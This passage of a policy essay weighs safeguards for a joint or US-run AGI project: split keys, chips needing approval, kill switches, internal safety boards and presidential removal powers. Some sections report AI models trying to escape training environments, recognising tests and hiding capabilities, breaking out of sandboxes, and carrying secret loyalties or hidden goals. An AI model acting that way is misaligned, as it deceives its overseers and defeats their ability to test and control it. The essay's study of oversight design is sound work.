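With nine founders, a simple version of this scheme would let any six unlock the weights. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 do not include the United States, so six allies could take a copy of the model against American wishes, even though they could not win a vote without American support. The United States would be unlikely to sign a treaty that allowed this.

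The founders could solve the problem by requiring two keys to unlock the weights. The United States would hold one, and any five of the eight allies could together reconstruct the other. Unlocking would still take six founders, but one would have to be the United States. Any four allies could still block it by refusing. This would match the voting rules much better than the plain version, but the United States could lock everyone else out by withholding its key.

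#### When the model is running

Encryption works well for stored weights, but chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and a popular model runs all day. Once the founders had approved the model's use in an American data centre, the United States could seize the machines and try to copy the weights. Some chips keep the weights encrypted until they reach a protected area inside the processor, but the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips does not cover physical attacks.

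An American contractor working in an American data centre could copy the weights earlier, during training. The weights change constantly during a training run, so they have to be on the chips for weeks or months before the founders have a finished file to lock. The contractor's staff would also know how to train another model, and locking the weights would not take that knowledge away.

### If the United States broke the treaty

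Suppose the United States took over the project's data centres on its own soil. Some safeguards would hold up much better than others.

| Safeguard | Likely effect after a seizure |
|---|---|
| Votes | None |
| Stop commands from abroad | Little, if the US had already cut the connections |
| Approvals that chips need to keep running | The chips stop until engineers defeat the lock |
| Split key | Stored models stay locked, but the US may be able to copy running ones |
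| Data centres in allied countries | The US loses half of the project's compute |

Losing half the compute would be a smaller setback than it sounds, because the compute used in frontier training runs grows so quickly. The United States would also have all the American chips outside the project, including those that companies use to serve customers. Allies could stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines, but that would take longer to have an effect.

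The safeguards would work best together. If the chips stopped for several months while engineers worked on the lock, the allies could use their own half of the data centres to catch up or bargain, but only if they also had the weights. The two-key scheme would be a disadvantage here, because the allies could not unlock a stored model without the American key. To avoid this, the founders could give the allies a running copy in their own data centres from the start. That would reduce the American advantage but give spies more places to steal the weights.

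Allied leaders might also hesitate to use a kill switch. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked whether a country would destroy a rival's compute if it expected to lose its own compute and wreck its own economy. Kokotajlo replied that the consequences should be severe, so that countries would use the threat only against something they feared even more. He conceded that they might not act if they thought a rival's move towards superintelligence was probably safe. Allies that rely on the United States for their defence would have a further reason to hesitate.

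This decision would be easier if the chips needed regular approval from the allies. The chips would then stop working if the allies did nothing, so the allies would not have to attack anything. The United States could still pressure them to keep sending approvals, but it would have to do so before it openly broke the treaty.

MacAskill's larger training runs would make the collapse of a joint project more dangerous. Kokotajlo points out that countries would race faster after a deal collapsed if they had built more compute in the meantime, which is why he wants the new data centres to be easy to destroy. If a joint project spent ten times as much as companies would have, whoever seized its American half could have far more compute than any company would have built alone.

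#### The Thor missiles

Britain and the United States shared physical control of nuclear missiles from 1959 to 1963. The Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles at bases in eastern England, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. Launching a missile required a British officer's key, and arming its warhead required an American officer's key. Neither country was supposed to be able to use the missiles in a nuclear attack without the other.

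Britain could have sent soldiers to take the American officers' keys, but it had little reason to try, because it would have gained control of 60 missiles and lost the ally it relied on most. In the AGI project, by contrast, the host would be the strongest member, and seizing the project might leave it needing its allies much less.

The two keys also controlled a single, obvious act. The project would have to control a model that thousands of people used at once, so its founders could not approve each use. An ally could withdraw its approval later, but it would first have to find out that someone was misusing the model.

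#### Chips that several governments must approve

Belfield describes another kind of shared control, in which the chips for a training run would start only after every party approved the work with a cryptographic signature. He compares this to "distributing a veto". It would help with the split key's weakness during training, because the allies could refuse a run before its weights existed.

If all nine founders had to sign, any one of them could stop all training. The designers could instead use the six-of-nine rule, with the United States as one of the six. They would also need a way to confirm that the chips were doing the approved work, because a developer could get approval for a harmless model and then train a dangerous one.

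Belfield instead proposed these chips to stop countries from smuggling chips or using them for unauthorised training. He treats them as a later step in an agreement on chip exports because the technology will take time to develop. On paper, MacAskill's allies would have much more protection than the partners in Belfield's allied project, whom the US would only consult. But Belfield's project would be easier to start because it doesn't have to wait for new chips.

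### Whether the United States would agree

The United States would have to share some control of a technology in which it already leads. MacAskill thinks it might agree to this to split costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Some American researchers might also prefer a joint project to one that their government ran alone.

MacAskill expects a single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That seems high, since a run would cost about $38 billion in 2030 at the growth rate Abecassis and colleagues used. But the project would have many other expenses. If it cost $1 trillion in total, and countries in good standing paid nothing for their 10 percent, the United States would pay about $578 billion and the other eight founders $167 billion between them. Later buyers would cover the remaining $256 billion if they bought all the shares available to them.

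Allies could also use the threats described earlier, such as withholding chipmaking machines. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects that to change if governments come to believe superintelligence is close, because countries that feared losing all their power would take greater risks. He adds that the threats might not need to be very believable, because the United States would still control most of what the project did.

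The same belief could make Washington less willing to share. If American leaders expected superintelligence within a year or two, they would have more to gain from keeping it to themselves and less need for future supplies of chips. So the best time to negotiate might be before they expect it that soon, when they still foresee needing their allies' supplies for several years. But MacAskill thinks a joint project is less likely then, because leaders who see AI as merely another important technology have less reason to accept such an unusual arrangement.

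He also suspects that the United States would reject kill switches that allies could use on American soil. He suggests a milder version in which each founder would own part of the project's chips and could destroy only its own. Allies that kept their chips at home would retain some protection, but they would lose any direct power over the American half, which they would have most reason to fear.

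### Whether it would be fast enough

A joint project could fall behind competitors while its members argued. MacAskill would limit the delays by letting the United States decide most questions alone. He would also have a small group of democracies agree on terms first, then make a deal with the United States, and then invite everyone else. Intelsat's founders kept their first talks small for similar reasons.

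Day-to-day work might then go quickly, but six governments would still have to agree before a model could be deployed. Leading companies now release several models a year. The founders could save time by agreeing on safety tests in advance and approving any model that passed, though they would need to update the tests as models improved.

Building the safeguards might take longer than negotiating the treaty. In July 2026, Kokotajlo put his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. Even if that is several years too early, the allies would have little time to design tamper-proof chips, manufacture them and fill data centres in several countries with them. A project that started without these safeguards would rely on votes and promises while its models were becoming most powerful.

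New training methods could also make the ban on outside training harder to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) describes methods that let distant computers train a model together over ordinary internet connections. It cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, though it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier. Regulators would have no central data centre to find and switch off. The same methods might also help the project train a model across several member countries.

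### Whether it would be fair

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks the United States would refuse to have less influence. He sees one country making all the decisions as the realistic alternative.

Excluded countries would get 10 percent of the equity, half divided equally among them and half by population. India, with nearly 18 percent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 percent. That is too little for a seat on the project's board, which MacAskill reserves for countries that account for more than 1 percent of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 percent equally, New Zealand would have about twice India's share, though its population is less than half a percent of India's. India could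 buy more equity, but a poorer country might not be able to.

MacAskill and Hadshar give several reasons not to represent everyone equally. If each country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country might gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They also worry that many people support authoritarian rule. In a survey they cite, 64 percent of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

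They also argue that moving from one ruler to a group of democracies matters much more than moving from those democracies to the whole world. The first step raises the number of people represented from one to hundreds of millions, while the second raises it only about tenfold. This is a good argument for putting several governments in charge rather than one person, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave out more than seven billion people, who could be harmed by decisions they had no part in.

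MacAskill's arrangement is meant to be temporary. Governments would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to design better institutions once they have had more time to think and have AGI to help. But they also argue that the first AGI project could quickly become powerful enough to act as a world government. If it did, its founders would have little need to bargain with anyone else over the permanent arrangement.

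MacAskill and Hadshar want excluded countries to receive "credible reassurances" that the project will respect their sovereignty. The draft treaty offers these countries a promise but no control over whether the project keeps running. The founders could make the promise more believable by letting a group of excluded countries control one of the approvals that the project's chips need to keep running. India and Brazil, for example, could then help stop a project that threatened them, although the founders would have to trust them not to stop it for other reasons.

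## How a centralised project would be supervised from inside

MacAskill's treaty would let governments restrain one another, but the engineers working on a dangerous model would probably be the first to notice the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out how a project could act on what they notice, assuming the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. Her central proposal is a board of technical experts that can refuse to let a model go any further. This would help against accidents, but much less against a president who ignored the refusal, because the board could not enforce it.

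### Four checkpoints

| Body | What it receives | What it decides | What it can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Results of the tests they run | What evidence to put to the board | Anyone can halt a training run briefly |
| Board | Safety cases, risk estimates, urgent reports | Whether a model passes each checkpoint | Training, internal use, new permissions, a restart after a halt |
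| Internal audit | Project records, urgent reports, complaints | Whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work | Nothing |
| Risk monitoring | Urgent reports and data on each model | How likely a catastrophe is | Nothing |
| President | Urgent reports | Strategy, including talks with rivals | Can halt a training run |

Suppose the project wants to train a model with eight times the effective compute of its last one. Before pre-training starts, the technical team gives the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller models and forecasts. The risk-monitoring team separately estimates the chance that the next stage will end in catastrophe, and looks several stages ahead. The run then goes ahead only if a supermajority of the board votes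 for it. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, approval takes four votes, so any two members could stop the run.

During the run, staff submit reports at regular intervals, whenever the model shows a listed dangerous ability, and each time effective compute grows by a set multiple. In 2025, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. An eightfold increase during the run would trigger three reports under OpenAI's rule and one under Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

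Suppose a junior engineer sees the model looking for a way out of its training environment. The engineer can have the run halted at once by telling a designated contact, a senior colleague who has never interacted with the model and so can't have been persuaded by it. Within about an hour, the engineer justifies the halt to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. If they find the threat credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it.

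Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this, and mentions a weaker version in which staff can only request a halt. Letting staff halt training themselves looks affordable. If New Carlisle's $35 billion cost is spread over five years, an idle hour there costs about $800,000, and a one-hour false alarm every week would waste less than 1 percent of training time.

The president could also order a halt, for example during a crisis with China. The data centre would have no outside connections, so the order would have to go through the same contact. Restarting the run would take a supermajority of the board.

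The board votes again after pre-training, before developers fine-tune the model. It votes a third time before anyone in the project can use the model for real work. The board can approve some uses and not others, so it might let safety researchers use the model but not let staff use it to help build its successor. After that, staff need the board's permission each time they want to connect the model to a new system, such as the internet, or give it more data or computing power.

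#### People who disagree

An engineer who thinks the board has made a mistake needs a slower way to object than the emergency halt. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes one based on the process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American civilian reactors. Three people, preferably experts from outside the objector's chain of command, would examine the objection and try to resolve it. A representative could argue the case so that the objector stays anonymous, and the objector could appeal. The project would have to deal with the objection, whereas many government dissent channels only make sure that leaders hear it. The process would also be open to contractors, who might do much of the project's work.

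The audit team would look for problems that nobody had complained about. It could be a special inspector general, like the one Congress set up for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and report to Congress. The risk-monitoring team would have no part in deciding what to build, so that a wish to go ahead would not influence its estimates. A 1983 report by the National Research Council recommended keeping risk assessment distinct from such decisions, but advised against using separate staff, who might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate the staff, but suggests weekly joint meetings.

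### Weak evidence and lost time

All of this depends on the safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A board that followed her rules strictly would therefore have to refuse some models, and she accepts that the project would probably have to pause.

Tests have also become harder to trust. She warned in 2025 that a model might recognise a test and hide its capabilities or intentions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test for misalignment. A model may behave the same when it suspects a test, but the board could not assume that it would.

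Anthropic's own results for the same model show the difficulty. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), researchers put the model in a deliberately weakened enclosure, and it used passwords or files from outside in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. The new model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. The improvement may be real, or the model may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test, and a board would have to vote without being sure which.

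A safety case could rely less on the model's intentions and more on containment. Staff would argue that the model could do little harm even if it tried, because it had no internet access, other systems checked its work and people could switch it off. The board could test these claims more directly than claims about intentions. But each new permission weakens containment, so the last checkpoint may matter most.

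Reviews also take time, which is a serious objection in a race. If each of four reviews took two weeks and all other work stopped, the reviews would delay the project by eight weeks for every new model. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most, so each delay would use up about 15 to 30 percent of that lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could run experiments while they waited.

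The objection becomes much stronger once AI does most of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a thirtyfold speed-up, where people might need thirty times as many hours to check the work. A two-week review would then hold up as much research as is normally done in 14 months. She wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up research, so that people can keep up. If the project's leaders thought they were losing to China, they would be under great pressure to raise that limit.

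A centralised project might also wrongly believe it is losing the race to AGI. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on false beliefs about how close Germany was to a bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a separate office track China's progress, because the people building AGI might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

### What earlier boards could refuse

The American government has supervised dangerous nuclear work in several ways, with very different legal powers.

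| Body | Power to refuse | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee, 1945 | None | The president |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Owned the bombs and licensed other people's work | The president, on weapons |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 | None, but it handled all atomic energy bills | Congress as a whole |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 1988 | None, but the energy secretary must answer it | The energy secretary, or the president in an emergency |
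| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1974 | Can refuse a licence | The courts, or Congress by a new law |

The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic energy, recommended dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. Four physicists advised the committee but were not members. Other Manhattan Project scientists objected to this recommendation in a report and a petition, but nobody had to answer them. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that experts on an AGI board should be full members whose decisions bind the project.

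#### Civilian control after 1946

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control of the atomic bomb from the Army to a commission of five people. The commission owned the country's atomic weapons and the factories that made their explosive material. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A liaison committee from the armed forces could object to the commission's actions, and the president settled any objection that the secretary of war or the navy supported.

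So civilian control constrained the generals but not the president. The commissioners could make bombs only with his express consent, given at least once a year, and he could order them to hand weapons to the armed forces. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an article on the reference site The President and the Bomb, notes that the Act did not cover the decision to use a weapon. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held nearly all the bombs but still needed the president's authority to use them.

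The commissioners had little power to refuse the president, as the decision on the hydrogen bomb showed. In October 1949 their scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build one, and the commissioners then split three to two against it. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, which was legal because the commissioners could only advise him on this.

Congress had also created a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in either group. The commissioners had to keep it "fully and currently informed". This was a good way to oversee secret work, since a few lawmakers could learn what the public could not and then change the law. But being informed did not make them cautious. The committee's chairman, Senator McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb.

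#### A board that officials must answer

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites and gives the energy secretary independent advice. The Board's *Enabling Legislation* (2016) describes the secretary as both "operator and regulator" of those sites. The head of a government AGI project might also hold both roles.

The secretary can reject that advice, but not quietly. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the steps:

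1. The Board sends a draft, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board publishes its recommendation, and the secretary has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to accept or reject it in writing.
3. If the secretary rejects any of it, the Board repeats or revises its advice.
4. The secretary makes a final decision within 30 days, publishes the reasons and sends them to six committees of Congress.

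These deadlines alone can add up to five months, in which time the compute used for frontier training nearly doubles. The process can take much longer. The secretary at least partly rejected a 2020 recommendation about nuclear safety requirements, and the Department of Energy's *Report to Congress* explaining the secretary's final decision is dated October 2021. In an emergency, the Board's advice goes to the president, who decides and must promptly give Congress the reasons.

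The NRC has the strongest power of the five, because nobody may run a commercial reactor without its licence. It is the closest model for Hastings-Woodhouse's board. The large difference is that an AGI board would be refusing permission to the government that appointed it, rather than to power companies.

### Whether the president could dismiss the board

In March 2025 Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for three reasons, worded exactly as they had been for the atomic energy commissioners. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that this protection was unconstitutional. They held that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him, so he must be able to remove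 them at will.

The ruling makes it harder to keep a board with binding powers independent of the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would not have.

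The justices left open whether Congress could still protect members of a body that exercises no executive power from dismissal, and a purely advisory board might be such a body. Congress may therefore have to choose between a board that can refuse the president and one whose members he can't easily dismiss.

Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics fear presidents will use the ruling against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Trump had already fired one of its commissioners in June 2025. Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy but also wants it to license reactors faster to meet the demand for power. The NRC is revising 47 regulations under an executive order. In a September letter, members of the Senate Appropriations Committee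 (2026) asked whether it had properly examined the revisions' combined effect on safety and independent oversight. They also asked for formal objections filed by NRC staff, which is a good reason for an AGI project to keep records of its staff's objections.

Congress could still make dismissals less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority to approve an action. Suppose a board has seven seats and the law requires five votes to approve a model. If three members refuse and the president fires them, the remaining four can't approve the model until the Senate confirms a replacement.

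The law would need to require five votes rather than two-thirds of the members in office, because otherwise the four remaining members could approve the model immediately. Congress would also need to stop the president from filling the empty seats with temporary appointees.

### Secrecy

Officials can more easily ignore a board's advice when the public can't see it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board relies heavily on publicity for its influence, but the duty to publish its advice does not cover classified information. Much of an AGI project's work would be classified, so a board with the same powers would lose most of its influence. Inspectors general have a similar problem because they must leave secrets out of their public reports.

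Whistleblowers would be in a weak position. American law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but experts disagree so much about AI that an engineer might be unable to prove one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help an engineer who went to Congress or an inspector general, but giving secrets to a newspaper would still be illegal.

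The executive branch could also silence a board member without dismissing them, by withdrawing their security clearance. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him. The level 5 security rules would make oversight even harder, because few people would be allowed to see the most sensitive work.

A small committee of Congress like the one created in 1946 would be the best available remedy, because its members could see secrets without needing a clearance from the president. The board would also need access that the project's managers couldn't limit. In 2019, Congress gave the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information, replacing the "ready access" in the earlier law.

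### Misuse by the people in charge

Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from the scope of her report, though she lists an internal coup among the crises a project should plan for and says that stopping one might take an emergency shutdown or the armed forces. The board she proposes would judge only whether a model was technically safe, so it would have no grounds to refuse a president who wanted a perfectly obedient model for spying on political opponents.

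*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen.

#### Loyal replacements for people

Anyone who seizes power today needs many others to cooperate. The plotters who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever commanded them, a leader would no longer need that cooperation. The same could happen inside an AGI project if AI replaced the engineers who might have refused an order or reported it.

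As a safeguard, the project would train its models to refuse to help anyone take power illegally, even the president or the project's own director. It would publish the rules the models are trained on so that outsiders could check whether the models followed them. It would also have to guard any version trained without the rules, since someone who obtained one could use it for what the rules forbid.

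The US government might resist a model that refused illegal orders, as it resisted Anthropic's limits on Claude. If the model refused only illegal orders, it would in principle meet the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". But officials and the model could disagree about what was legal, and the officials would probably want to make the final decision.

#### Secret loyalties

A project's leaders could train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in every test. Armed forces might then put it in charge of weapons without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. The model could also pass this loyalty on to the successors it helps to build.

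Outside auditors would have to check the model for hidden goals, and they would need much more than chat access to do so. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could use the model but had no access to either, and it failed. This was one artificial case, and a model that can recognise an audit would be harder to examine, but the result is good evidence that auditors need to see how developers trained the model.

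Training logs would help for the same reason. If every change needed two people's approval and left a record that neither could delete, a conspirator would have to recruit others or leave traces. The auditors should not owe their jobs to the project's director, who might be the conspirator.

#### Exclusive access

The people who control a project could also keep its best model for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons better than anyone else. They could do this without tampering with the model. By the time others got a similar model, the group might already be too powerful to remove.

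Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems. In the United States, these could include Congress and the courts as well as the president's officials. A committee of Congress could use the same model to look for flaws in a plan or signs of abuse in the logs. It would need enough computing power, because a thousand copies of a model could do far less than a million. Each new group of users would give spies another target, so these users should probably run the model in the project's data centres rather than hold copies of the weights.

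Logs of how people use the model would make secret preparations easier to detect, if someone outside the president's control could read them. Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer can compromise all of them. A country that had merged its developers into one project could not do this, because it would have only one supplier.

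### If the president overrules the board

Suppose Congress has adopted Hastings-Woodhouse's design. The board has seven members, and five must agree before the project can use a model internally. The board votes four to three to let a new model carry out AI research, one vote short of approval. The president has a report that China is two months behind and orders the director to use the model anyway.

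Truman could lawfully overrule the atomic energy commissioners in 1950, but a president who overruled the AI project's board would be breaking the law if Congress had made the board's vote binding. The president's lawyers might reply that Congress can't restrict a commander-in-chief in an emergency. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument when Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, though it might be more receptive if the case involved a secret weapons project.

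#### In a national project

The staff could act soonest. The director could refuse the order, and the engineers could decline to start the model or ask the designated contact to halt it. The president could keep replacing them until someone agreed. Richard Nixon did this in October 1973, when he wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it, and the next official in line carried out the order. The public outcry over the resignations then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. If the AGI project's staff could not say why they had resigned, there might be no outcry. And if AI did most of their work, the president would need to find only a few people willing to continue.

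The three members who voted no and the inspector general could tell Congress, but the president could dismiss all of them. Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Congress could cut off the project's money or pass a new law, but it would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Removing the president would take two-thirds of the Senate.

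A court could act faster, if somebody with a right to sue knew about the order. Anthropic got its first court order against the government 27 days after the Pentagon's ban began. That is quick for a court, but a model doing research at thirty times the normal speed would have done more than two years' worth by then.

In a national project, people could stop the president only if they refused together or acted quickly, and the design includes few physical barriers to help them. One such barrier would be chips that need regular approval to keep running, as some proposals for joint projects suggest. The board and a judge might each have to approve the model's use. The president would then need engineers who could bypass the lock on the chips, as well as staff who would obey. But the president could try to replace the board's keyholder, and the Supreme Court might object to the arrangement for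 the reasons it gave in June.

#### In an allied project

How well allies could supervise the project from inside depends on what they control. In Belfield's version, the United States would only consult them, so they could do no more than complain, leave or publicise what had happened. Publicity would still have some value, because the president could not dismiss a British minister who spoke out or revoke their British security clearance.

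For the same reason, a joint project could have a stronger safety board. If Britain, Japan and the Netherlands each appointed a member, the American president could not fire those members or quietly replace them with people who would vote yes. He could still keep them out of an American data centre, and an American court might not enforce their decision.

The allies in MacAskill's proposal would have kill switches as well as votes, but they could use them only if they knew about the order. The treaty would therefore need to list internal use as a major decision, which it doesn't clearly do now. It would also need to require the board to send any refusal to every founding government at the same time as it sends it to the president.

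Allied leaders might still give in, especially after seeing the same report about China. But if the project's chips couldn't run the model without the allies' approval, the president would have to persuade them before the model started work, and they would have time to ask why three board members had voted no.
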